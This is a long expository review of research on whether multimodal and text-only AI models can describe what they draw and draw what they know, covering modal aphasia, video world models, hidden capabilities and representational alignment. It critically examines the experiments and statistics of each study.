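Aerni and colleagues use the term *modal aphasia* for a model's failure to describe in words what it can draw. In people, aphasia is an inability to produce or understand language. They first looked for modal aphasia in a commercial product, ChatGPT-5, using nine famous film posters. In separate conversations, they asked for a picture of each poster and a written description of it. ChatGPT often refuses to copy posters for copyright reasons, so they uploaded a photograph of a white wall and asked what the poster would look like hanging there.

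Claude Opus 4.1 compared each picture and description with the original poster, wrote a checklist for the poster and graded both answers against it. The researchers repeated this three times and corrected the checklists by hand. On average, the pictures failed about 6% of the items and the descriptions failed 45%. The description of the second Harry Potter poster has Harry holding a lit wand instead of a sword, and adds Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix.

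The way the checklists were built explains only part of the gap. Each invented detail became its own item, such as "Snape should not be present", so a description that invented Snape was certain to fail it. In one grading run, 21 of the 143 items were of this kind. The descriptions failed 20 of these and the pictures failed none. Without those items, the descriptions still failed 43 of the remaining 122 (35%) and the pictures failed 6 (5%).

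The results from Aerni and colleagues do not estimate how often this effect occurs, because they picked detailed posters that ChatGPT had memorised well and, when it made several pictures, kept the most accurate one. They also left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters at all.

The pictures are also close to a pure case of a memorised pairing. Apart from the actors' faces, they matched the originals almost pixel for pixel. ChatGPT could copy Harry's sword without knowing that he holds one. The poster must be stored somewhere in the system for ChatGPT to reproduce it, but the descriptions show that the part that writes text can't access most of the details.

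ChatGPT could use separate parts to draw and to describe. If it hands the request to an image model with its own memory, the result is no stranger than Midjourney drawing a scene that BLIP-2 misreads. Aerni and colleagues reply that GPT-5 can edit a picture accurately over several messages, which they think requires a shared representation of text and images. Even a separate image model, they argue, would probably work from internal states that could also be turned into text. These are educated guesses, since GPT-5's architecture isn't public. They also asked ChatGPT to "visualize" each poster before describing it, and the descriptions still had far more errors than the pictures. But ChatGPT made no picture at that step, so the test is weak evidence on whether drawing first would help.

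### Six hundred invented people

Aerni and colleagues addressed the objection about separate parts using two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. Each has a language model at its centre and other networks that convert pictures into the language model's internal vectors and back. They trained only the language model and froze everything else, so anything either model learned about the new material had to be stored in the same network that produces its written answers.

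The experiment used 600 portraits of fictional people, made with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options (such as a scarf, or none). Each portrait got a random name, such as "Halsey Welson", and the models learned to produce the portrait from the name. A vision-language model then checked the four features in the portraits the models produced. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour someone's eyes are. Guessing would score about 20% on these questions.

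The portraits matched the training data well, but the answers were barely better than guesses. The answers were about a third as accurate as the portraits, which would put the portraits' accuracy somewhere above 60%, well above chance but not perfect. Janus-Pro got eye colour wrong more often than hair colour, probably because eyes take up so little of the picture.

Harmon is poor at text in general, which could explain its bad answers. To check, the researchers replaced the person's name with a description of the face in German and asked the same questions. Harmon's answers were mediocre but clearly better than chance, so weak language skills can't be the whole explanation. The scoring also favoured text, because the researchers excluded any answer that nobody could match to an option instead of counting it as wrong.

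The reversal problem that may have affected GapEval's editing experiments can't explain the result, because here both tasks start from the name.

A fairer objection is that the training included no text about anyone's hair. A network could learn to produce certain image tokens after "Halsey Welson" without connecting them with the word "blonde". A person could picture the face and read off the answer, but these models had to answer without producing the portrait first. Aerni and colleagues suggest that models may need to draw as part of their reasoning. This might work for the portraits if the model can read its own pictures well enough, although the models in RealUnify did worse when they drew before answering.

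### Invented words for colours and shapes

The portraits can't test how models handle new cases, because a name paired with one face has to be memorised. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with simple images, each showing one shape in one corner of a patterned, coloured background. Six colours, five patterns, four positions and seven shapes gave 840 possible images. Every colour, pattern, position and shape had its own invented word, and each prompt consisted of four such words. The models trained on 672 of the combinations and never saw the other 168.

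Both models drew the unseen combinations with high accuracy. They had no stored picture to copy, so they must have learned what each word contributes to an image. This meets at least a mild form of the standard for cross-modal recognition set at the start of the report. It is mild because each colour word appeared in about 112 training images, and the missing combinations were scattered among the ones the models had seen.

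Then the researchers asked the same models, in text, which of the six colours "pectatinul" meant. The answers were poor overall, and sometimes no better than guessing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected by chance. It scored about 23% on shapes, where chance is 14%.

The exact text scores shouldn't be given much weight, because with one question per word and three training runs, there would be only 12 answers about positions and 21 about shapes. A score of 23% on 21 questions is about five right answers, and guessing would give three. Janus-Pro's text scores were clearly far below 97%, but there are too few answers to tell whether it knew anything about the shape words or was worse than chance on positions.

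This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has one concept of red and attaches new words to it. If training had linked "pectatinul" to the concept the model already used for "red", the model should have been able to pick "red" from a list of six. More likely, training built a new route from the invented word to red pixels that bypasses the ordinary word. The model can draw with the concept and combine it with others, but it can't name it.

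### Facts taught in text and tested in pictures

UniSandbox, a set of tests that Niu and colleagues built from invented material, includes an experiment in the opposite direction. They invented ten characters and taught each one to a model through 40 text-only questions and answers. One character, Kaelorix, is a blond boy whose favourite fruit and flower are the strawberry and the sunflower. Niu and colleagues accepted a training run only if the model could then answer every question about the character correctly in text.

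The model then had to draw a portrait or "Kaelorix's favorite fruit" when given the character's name, and the matching portrait when given a description of the character's attributes. A vision-language model captioned each picture and then compared the caption with the right answer, without looking at the picture again.

| Model | Starting from the name | Starting from the attributes | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
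| BLIP3-o | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Janus-Pro | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | 63% | 15% | 44% |

These models had just answered every text question about the characters, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Poor drawing can't explain them either, at least for the fruit and flowers, because a strawberry is easy to draw and BAGEL's score rose from 10% to 63% when it could first write out what it had learnt.

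The percentages fit a test with 30 pictures of the first kind and 20 of the second. If those numbers are right, BAGEL got 3 pictures correct without written reasoning and 22 with it, a large effect even for a small test. The differences between the models are much less certain. Niu and colleagues think BLIP3-o did best because of its extra learned queries, but it beat Qwen-Image by only four pictures.

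For support, they translated the internal states of BLIP3-o's queries into the nearest words, and found words about the character ("kid", "male") in the middle queries and words about the fruit ("strawberry") in the last ones. That is roughly the order in which a person might work out the answer. But BLIP3-o got four out of five of these requests wrong, so either the right word often didn't appear or the generator often didn't use it.

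Reasoning in text barely helped BAGEL with requests that started from the attributes. After learning that Kaelorix likes strawberries, it usually couldn't identify Kaelorix from the strawberries. Niu and colleagues compare this to the reversal problem in language models. Because the failure persisted when BAGEL reasoned in text, much of it probably comes from the language side of the model.

The success from the name also has a simple explanation. As in RealUnify, BAGEL in effect rewrites its own prompt, so the fact reaches its image side as a word, and the image side only has to draw a strawberry.

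### Sums, arbitrary rules and training on the answers

UniSandbox also tests whether a model can work something out while drawing. In the arithmetic tasks, the model has to calculate how many objects to draw, such as 3 − 2 erasers, and some prompts require a chain of two or three calculations. In the rule tasks, the prompt might say that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, then ask for the animal that A represents. Each set of rules comes with two requests that have different answers, and the model gets credit only if it draws both correctly.

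BAGEL averaged 3% when it drew directly and 51% when it reasoned in text first. Niu and colleagues then tried to train it to draw without the written reasoning. They had BAGEL solve thousands of such tasks with written reasoning and used its own image-reading side to filter out pictures that didn't match the request. They then deleted the reasoning and trained BAGEL on the remaining pairs of requests and pictures. The last column of the table gives the results of that training. The arithmetic training used only single calculations, and the rule training moved from one step to three.

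| Task | Drawing directly | Reasoning in text first | Drawing directly, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One calculation | 7% | 60% | 29% |
| Two calculations | 6% | 44% | 27% |
| Three calculations | 4% | 23% | 16% |
| One-step rule | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Two-step rule | 0% | 57% | 46% |
| Three-step rule | 0% | 46% | 27% |

Niu and colleagues note that training on single calculations also helped with longer ones, and suggest that BAGEL had absorbed abstract principles of reasoning. But the training may mainly have taught it to draw a few undistorted objects of the right kind. Before training, BAGEL may have lost most of its marks by drawing several kinds of object or distorted ones, which the judge counted as errors. After training, it scored 29% on the single calculations. The answers to these were all between one and four, so a generator that drew the right object in a random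 number from one to four would score about 25%. On the longer calculations, where the answers could go up to six, BAGEL's scores also weren't far above what random small numbers would give. A table of how many objects it drew for each correct answer would show whether it had learned to calculate.

The rule tasks are better evidence. Choosing at random between the two objects would get both requests right 25% of the time, and always drawing the same object would score zero. After training, BAGEL scored 64% on one-step rules, 46% on two-step rules, and 27%, about the rate for guessing, on three-step rules. Each prompt sets its own arbitrary rules, so a stored link between "A" and "cat" wouldn't help. BAGEL seems to have learned to follow a short chain of rules without writing out the steps.

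That required care over the order of training. When the researchers trained BAGEL on two-step or three-step rules from the start, it drew one of the two objects every time, regardless of the rule. This gets half of the individual requests right, which was apparently enough reward for training to settle on that behaviour. Scoring the requests one by one would have given 50%, which would have looked like progress.

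### Videos that look right without the law

A generated video of a ball rolling at a steady speed looks like evidence that the model knows how balls move. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training video diffusion models on up to three million simulated videos of coloured shapes moving in two dimensions. The models received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to generate the rest. The experiment involved no text, so it doesn't test cross-modal recognition, but it shows how much a fitting output can prove when researchers know exactly what the model has seen.

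A program measured the speed of each ball in the generated video and compared it with the simulator:

e = (1 / (N · |T|)) · Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢ(t) − v̂ᵢ(t)|

Here N is the number of balls, |T| is the number of usable frames, v is the measured speed and v̂ is the true speed. Even the simulator's own videos give an error of 0.010, because the measurement isn't perfect.

For balls with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012 on steady motion, which is about as good as the measurement allows. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but did not consistently reduce the error outside it. One model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. Someone who had tested only speeds inside the training range would have concluded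 that the model had learned the law of inertia.

Kang and colleagues argue that outside its training range the model imitates the closest training example. They trained one model only on fast balls, some moving left and some right. When they gave it a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round and went left. In another test, they gave a model trained on red balls and blue squares opening frames that showed a red square. The square turned into a ball as soon as those frames ended, without exception in 1,400 trials of this kind. When attributes conflicted, the models preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

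The study's web page, also titled *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, offers an explanation for this order. Changing a ball's colour changes nearly every pixel in it, whereas turning it into a square changes only the corners. To check this, the researchers used a blue ball and a red ring, where a change of shape alters a large area. Colour no longer always took priority over shape. The page also reports that adding a written description of the starting scene made no difference inside the training range and clearly increased the errors outside it. The description only repeated what the frames already showed, so a model with broad knowledge from text might still do better.

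Inside the training range, the models could do more than imitate the closest example. When the researchers removed a block of speeds from the middle of the collision data, the models filled the gap well, as long as the training data included speeds on every side of it. In the steady-motion test, they also handled small gaps, but not large ones.

The models could also handle new combinations of objects. In a second simulator, each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars, jars and sticks, which fall and hit each other. The researchers held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically impossible.

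| Combinations in training | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations and not just the amount of data. That is plausible, but the model trained on 60 combinations also had ten times as many videos as the model trained on six, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. The human evaluation was also less strict than the speed measurements. A video could differ from the simulator and still pass if it looked reasonable, so the 10% includes only obvious failures, not all wrong predictions.

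Later publications mostly agree about current video models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that they reproduce regularities, such as objects falling downwards, without enforcing physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out a further difficulty with models that take text. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall because of the prompt, regardless of what the model has learned about gravity. Kang's models avoid this problem because they were given only the opening frames.

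Video models' failure outside the training range may not be permanent, however. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) proposes a method meant to make them extrapolate, and tests it on five tasks built with Kang's first simulator. In one comparison on steady motion, position errors outside the training range run from 0.705 down to 0.046, and the lowest is almost the same as the corresponding error inside the range, 0.044. So it seems possible to build a model that extrapolates this very simple law. But if the design already favours smooth, steady motion, the model's success comes partly from that design rather than from what it learnt from videos.

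### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a bad output that the model lacks the concept. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studied this by training a small diffusion model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then testing whether it could draw a small blue one. The model received numbers for the size and colour instead of words.

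They tracked its pictures throughout training. At first, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the three familiar kinds. Then, quite suddenly, the pictures turned towards the right answer. How soon the model learned size or colour depended on what Park and colleagues call the concept signal:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

G turns a list of concept values z into a picture, so σᵢ measures how much the picture changes when concept i changes a little. If the red and blue are very different, the signal for colour is strong and the model learns colour sooner. This is close to the explanation for Kang's moving shapes, where the models also preserved whatever changed the most pixels.

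Surprisingly, around the time of the turn, Park and colleagues could make the model draw small blue circles by altering its internal representations, although ordinary requests still failed. Those requests worked after enough further training. The model had the ability well before ordinary requests could trigger it, which Park and colleagues connect with the distinction between competence and performance.

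Interventions like this need some caution, because the researchers who make them know the answer. If they push the internal state towards "small" and "blue", part of the success may come from the push. But the model had never seen small and blue together, and it still produced a sensible picture when both changed at once, which counts in its favour.

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that diffusion models trained on data of this kind learn concepts one after another, in an order that reflects the structure of the data, and can then produce combinations they have never seen. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

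Hidden abilities complicate the results on modal aphasia. Aerni and colleagues showed that ordinary questions didn't get the meaning of "pectatinul" out of their models, but another method might have. BAGEL's strawberries are a larger-scale example. The drawings alone suggested that it couldn't use what it had learned about Kaelorix, but adding one writing step completely changed the result.

### From small models to commercial ones

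Park and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis. That is about the right level of confidence for a study of circles in 32 × 32 pixel images, although they also found similar learning patterns with photographs of faces. In the circle experiments, the hidden phase ended with more training. A large model might stay in that phase for concepts that are rare in its data, such as an obscure orchid, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

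Aerni and colleagues make the bolder claim that modal aphasia is "a fundamental property of current unified multimodal models", but two small open models and one product are not enough to support it. The invented faces also differ from most real concepts, because the models never read anything about them. A large model has presumably read many descriptions of carnations and seen captioned photographs of them. Film posters are unusual in being widely seen but seldom described, which is why the researchers chose them. A useful follow-up to the face experiment would add written descriptions of 300 of the people to the training data. If the model could then describe the other 300, it would only have lacked practice in putting its pictures into words. If it couldn't, the case for a deeper barrier would be much stronger.

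Fine-tuning may also store facts in an unusually narrow form. Niu and colleagues trained BAGEL on 40 questions about a character for 60 rounds, whereas a model picks up facts about carnations from thousands of different pages. This repetitive training could explain some of the failure to draw Kaelorix's strawberries. But the fact can't have been stored very narrowly, since BAGEL could write it down when preparing to draw a picture, a situation the training hadn't covered.

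For the video models, the main difference is size. Kang's largest had 456 million parameters, about 20 times as many as the smallest, and was trained only on simple shapes. Errors outside the training range stayed high across that range of sizes, which is a reason to doubt that size alone would fix them. But real footage shows balls moving at almost every everyday speed, so ordinary requests would rarely take a model trained on it outside its training range. Having learnt the physical law would matter for requests such as a ball thrown on a planet with three times Earth's gravity, where there is little footage to imitate.

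All these experiments are most useful as evidence of what is possible. A network can draw a concept correctly in new combinations and still be unable to name it, and a model can hold a fact in text without using it in a picture. So unless someone has tested a particular commercial system, we can't safely infer that it can name what it draws, or that it will use in pictures what it knows in text. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can repeat the poster experiment on ChatGPT. The face experiment requires control over which parts of the model learn, and only OpenAI has that control for ChatGPT.

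## What models trained on one modality show about another

If a model trained only on text can produce a recognisable carnation, it must have learned the flower's shape from text, because it has no stored photographs to copy. In early 2023 many leading language models were text-only, and researchers tested them by asking for drawings and tunes written as code.

### A unicorn and some tunes

The best-known drawing comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams from shapes and coordinates, and the result was crude but recognisable. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put one back, it did.

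Asking GPT-4 to add a missing horn to the code for a unicorn is a better test than asking it to draw the unicorn, because it might have seen code for a unicorn in training. To add the horn, it had to work out which of the listed shapes was the head. The difficulty depends on the code, since a comment saying "head" beside an ellipse would reveal the answer.

GPT-4 also wrote tunes in ABC notation, which uses letters for notes and numbers for their lengths. The researchers reported that it was weak at harmony. The notation may be part of the reason. A melody runs from left to right like a sentence, but the notes that sound together in a harmony can be on different lines of the text.

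*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a stricter check for memorised drawings. The model must draw an object rotated or upside down without using functions such as "rotate" that would transform the drawing for it. A model that can only recite code for upright objects should fail. The model must also draw a line along the top of the canvas, and if the line is in the right place, the model has at least understood the instruction.

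### A vision test for language models

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, tested drawing on a much larger scale. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write programs, in four programming languages, that would draw 1,500 descriptions of shapes, 1,000 common objects given by name and 1,000 captions of photographs. They scored each drawing by using CLIP to rank all the captions in the same group by how well they matched it. A score of 100% meant that the right caption came first, and chance was 50%. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgements.

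The models could draw combinations of unrelated things, such as a cake shaped like a car, and arrange bicycles in a row. They did worse on scenes than on shapes, and their drawings had little texture. All of them had trouble drawing digits. Their training text contains many numbers but rarely describes what a 7 looks like, and programs normally print digits instead of drawing them.

For a recognition test, people had two minutes to draw an object or scene, and the drawing tool recorded their steps as code. No model could have trained on this code, and it had no comments to reveal the subject. The models read the code and chose the drawing's subject from five options.

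| Model | Objects (162 drawings) | Scenes (113 drawings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davinci (an older GPT-3.5) | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

Only one of these six results is clearly better than guessing. GPT-3.5 got about 43 of the 113 scenes right, where guessing would get about 23. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models can fail to recognise things they draw well, the pattern the Generative AI Paradox describes. But the two tasks weren't equally hard. A model can draw the most typical frog it knows, whereas in the recognition test it had to recognise whatever someone drew in two minutes, and it failed on unusual depictions. A fairer test would give each model code written by another model, with the comments and names removed.

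The researchers also told a model that its code didn't accurately represent the concept and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings scored nearly as well as GPT-4's. The model never saw its drawings, and the message was the same whatever was wrong, so the improvement had to come from knowledge it already had. Choosing the best of 20 separate drawings gave lower scores, so selection doesn't explain the gain. A first drawing can therefore understate what a model knows, much as ordinary requests did for the hidden small blue circles.

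Finally, Sharma and colleagues trained a vision network without labels on 1.3 million images, which they made by randomly blending 80,000 of the drawings. They then froze the network and trained one final layer on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The table compares the drawings with other training pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
| --- | --- |
| None (random network) | 4.4% |
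| Random overlapping shapes | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language models' drawings | 36.2% |
| Shaders-21k (patterns from thousands of programs) | 44.8% |
| Shaders-21k and the drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

The drawings clearly taught the network something useful about photographs, but it is less clear that the objects in them mattered. Training on random overlapping shapes, which depict nothing, still gave 20.0% accuracy, and adding the drawings to Shaders-21k raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A useful control would be to train on the same drawings with their parts moved to random positions. If the network did just as well, it would have learned from edges and colours, and the language models' knowledge of objects such as frogs would have contributed little.

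### Pictures hidden in the text

Sharma and colleagues point out that their "text" means every kind of string on the internet, including code. Someone who shares a TikZ drawing of a unicorn often says what it is, and may label the legs and the mane in comments, which gives a language model something close to a captioned picture in another format. Likewise, a folk tune in ABC notation usually comes with a title.

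These experiments show that a model can learn about shapes without receiving any pixels, but not that it can learn about them from ordinary descriptions alone, such as "a unicorn looks like a horse with a horn". To test that, a developer would have to remove from the training data every program that draws a recognisable object, leave in the manual for the drawing language, and then ask the trained model to draw a unicorn.

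Most leading models no longer provide a clean test of what training on one modality teaches about another, because they have trained on images and often on sound. When one of them draws a good unicorn in code, it may be relying on pictures of unicorns. The TikZ unicorn, like the avocado armchair, has also become too famous to be a good test. Researchers can still use text-only models, but some of these train partly on text written by other models that may have trained on images.

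### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux put a similar problem to the philosopher John Locke. He asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which by looking alone after gaining sight. According to *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, both Molyneux and Locke thought the person could not.

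The question is interesting because it is about the first look. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that a person who succeeds immediately has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look, so the success must come from something sight and touch already have in common. A person who succeeds a week later may have learned the connection.

Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five children, aged 8 to 17, who had gained sight through treatment. The children could tell objects apart by sight, but at first they were poor at matching what they saw to what they had felt. This suggests that the answer to Molyneux's question is no, though the children improved within days, apparently through learning.

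*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports an objection to this negative answer by the philosopher John Schwenkler. The children might have told objects apart by simple features, such as the number of lines, without yet seeing their shapes properly. If so, they failed because their sight was still poor, and the study doesn't show whether touch and sight share a code for shape.

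A text-only model can't receive pictures, so researchers have to build a connection before it can take Molyneux's test. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) cite work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. A linear map can only stretch, rotate and combine the numbers it receives, so the two models must already have organised information in somewhat similar ways. Huh and colleagues compare this with the children, who needed some visual experience but not much.

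But fitting the map requires pictures paired with text, and a map between two large vectors can contain millions of adjustable numbers. Some of the connection between carnations and the word "carnation" may therefore have been learned during the fitting. The closest equivalent to the children's first look would be to fit the map on pairs that include no flowers and then show the system a carnation. The children had also held the objects themselves, which gave them an advantage over language models, which have only what people wrote.

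### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, pictures and captions are two sets of shadows. They argue that as models get larger and learn more tasks, fewer representations of the data will work for all the tasks, so the models end up with similar ones.

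They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some training methods make the similarity of two items approach a quantity called pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that each item appears in a scene, and P(a, b) is the probability that both do. If carnations and greeting cards each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.2%, they occur together 20 times as often as by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0. If every scene had exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

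Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. For colours, though, the prediction holds fairly well. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and colour words by how language models represent them. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

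### Comparing neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*. They took a collection of n pictures with captions, called a gallery. For each picture i, the vision model gives the set Sᵢ of the k most similar pictures. For the caption of the same picture, the language model gives the set Tᵢ of the k most similar captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

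m = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

Here is an invented example with five pairs and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnation | peony, tulip | tulip, greeting card | 0.5 |
| Peony | carnation, tulip | carnation, tulip | 1 |
| Tulip | carnation, peony | carnation, peony | 1 |
| Greeting card | carnation, peony | carnation, tulip | 0.5 |
| Bicycle | greeting card, tulip | greeting card, peony | 0.5 |

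The average is 0.7, but two unrelated models would score k / (n − 1), or 0.5, by chance. The bicycle's score also counts its closeness to the greeting card, although the two have little in common, because the gallery contains nothing closer.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers in the two models. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16. That is about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

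Other comparisons make 0.16 easier to judge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found scores above 0.3 for pictures with cleaner captions, and about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored higher than CLIP's own two encoders, even though those were trained together. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports the idea of a common structure, reporting that the pictures people prefer for a caption are closer to the language model's representation of that caption than the pictures they reject.

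### Corrections for model size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the way similarity is measured can favour large models. Measures that compare all the distances in one model with all the distances in the other give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when the vectors are random. Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs.

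The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole calculation many times, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected version of a score s is:

s′ = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

In an invented example, a score of 0.40 falls to 0.08 if τ is 0.35, while a score of 0.16 falls only to 0.13 if τ is 0.03.

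For one common measure of overall similarity, the correction lowered the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues say that convergence in the overall arrangement "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

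### Larger galleries and newer models

How much a vision model and a language model agree on nearest neighbours depends on the number of candidates. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) expanded the gallery from 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 15 million. The share of the 10 nearest neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. In a small gallery, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

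The score drops partly because a larger gallery makes the test stricter. But pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger galleries, so the stricter test doesn't explain the whole drop. When k stayed at 1% of the gallery, the score for pictures and captions was stable. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. By their reckoning, Gröger's "local" neighbourhoods are also broad, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery.

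They then tried much longer captions, in case the short ones had left out what the pictures showed. Scores improved with captions of up to about 100 to 250 words, but stayed well below those for models of the same modality. One result doesn't fit their conclusion so well. They compared how two models rank the distances between pictures, using the agreement between vision models as the standard. Vision and language models reached 77–85% of that standard within single ImageNet categories, but only 51–58% across all the pictures. If the models disagreed mainly about details, we would expect the lower figure within categories.

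It is also uncertain whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the strongest recent ones didn't follow the earlier trend between alignment with vision models and scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted these models' alignment less accurately than their average alignment did. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* replies that noisy Wikipedia captions hide the trend. With detailed captions written by people, alignment had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

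The reply is convincing about the captions. But its 21 models include old ones such as BLOOMZ, so the correlation could be high even if alignment had stopped rising among the newest models. It also used 1,024 pairs at a time, so it doesn't answer the objection about larger galleries.

### What similar geometry leaves open

Two models can have similar neighbours without either being able to recognise anything in the other's modality. The score measures only how similarly they arrange things, and calculating it relies on the researchers already knowing which caption belongs to which picture. A vision model and a language model with a score of 0.3 can't match a carnation to its caption unless someone connects them. CLIP can, although its score is lower.

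The similarity may also come from human sight rather than from the structure of reality. Most writers can see, and they describe carnations and peonies in similar words because the flowers look similar to them. A language model can pick up the resemblance from their sentences. The text carries visual information, but it comes from what people have seen, so a language model trained on such writing doesn't provide independent evidence of how the world is organised.

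*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models in different modalities have similar structures but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues say that models converge towards a probability distribution over events in the world. The paper objects that such a distribution isn't a representation, so it can't be the representation that all the models end up with. This objection is to the philosophical claim, and the measurements don't depend on that claim.

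*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what gives an internal state its content. A state that becomes active for carnations and also for peonies in dim light might represent carnations and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a carnation or a dimly lit peony" and always be right. The state has the same neighbours under either interpretation, so if a vision model and a language model both had such a state, their agreement wouldn't show which interpretation is correct. The paper suggests studying what a representation does in a task, which is close to the view that a state gets its meaning from what training selected it to do.

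Similar geometry also doesn't show that a generator uses the information. Janus-Pro could draw the colour that "pectatinul" stood for but often couldn't name it, and a high alignment score between its pictures and its words wouldn't have changed that. To find out whether a generator relies on an internal pattern when it draws a carnation, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the drawn flower changes.

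## What is represented inside image and music generators

To find such a pattern, researchers often start by training a probe, a small classifier, on a network's internal activations. Suppose they record a generator's activations while it draws 500 carnations and 500 peonies. If a probe trained on the activations from some of these drawings can identify the flower in the rest, the activations contain information about which flower is being drawn.

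The probe's success may be partly due to the probe itself. Activations can consist of thousands of numbers, so a probe can find a combination that separates the flowers by luck. To guard against this, researchers can test it on drawings left out of its training. They can also train the same probe, for comparison, on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still passes on some information about its input. They can also check whether something simpler, such as the picture's average colour, separates the flowers. If carnations are mostly red and peonies mostly pink, a probe could succeed without the network having any concept of either flower.

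Even a probe that passes these checks can't show that the generator uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations during generation. If they replace the carnation pattern with the peony pattern and a peony appears in the same vase, the pattern affects which flower the generator draws. Interventions need a control too, usually a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance will change the picture somehow.

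### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

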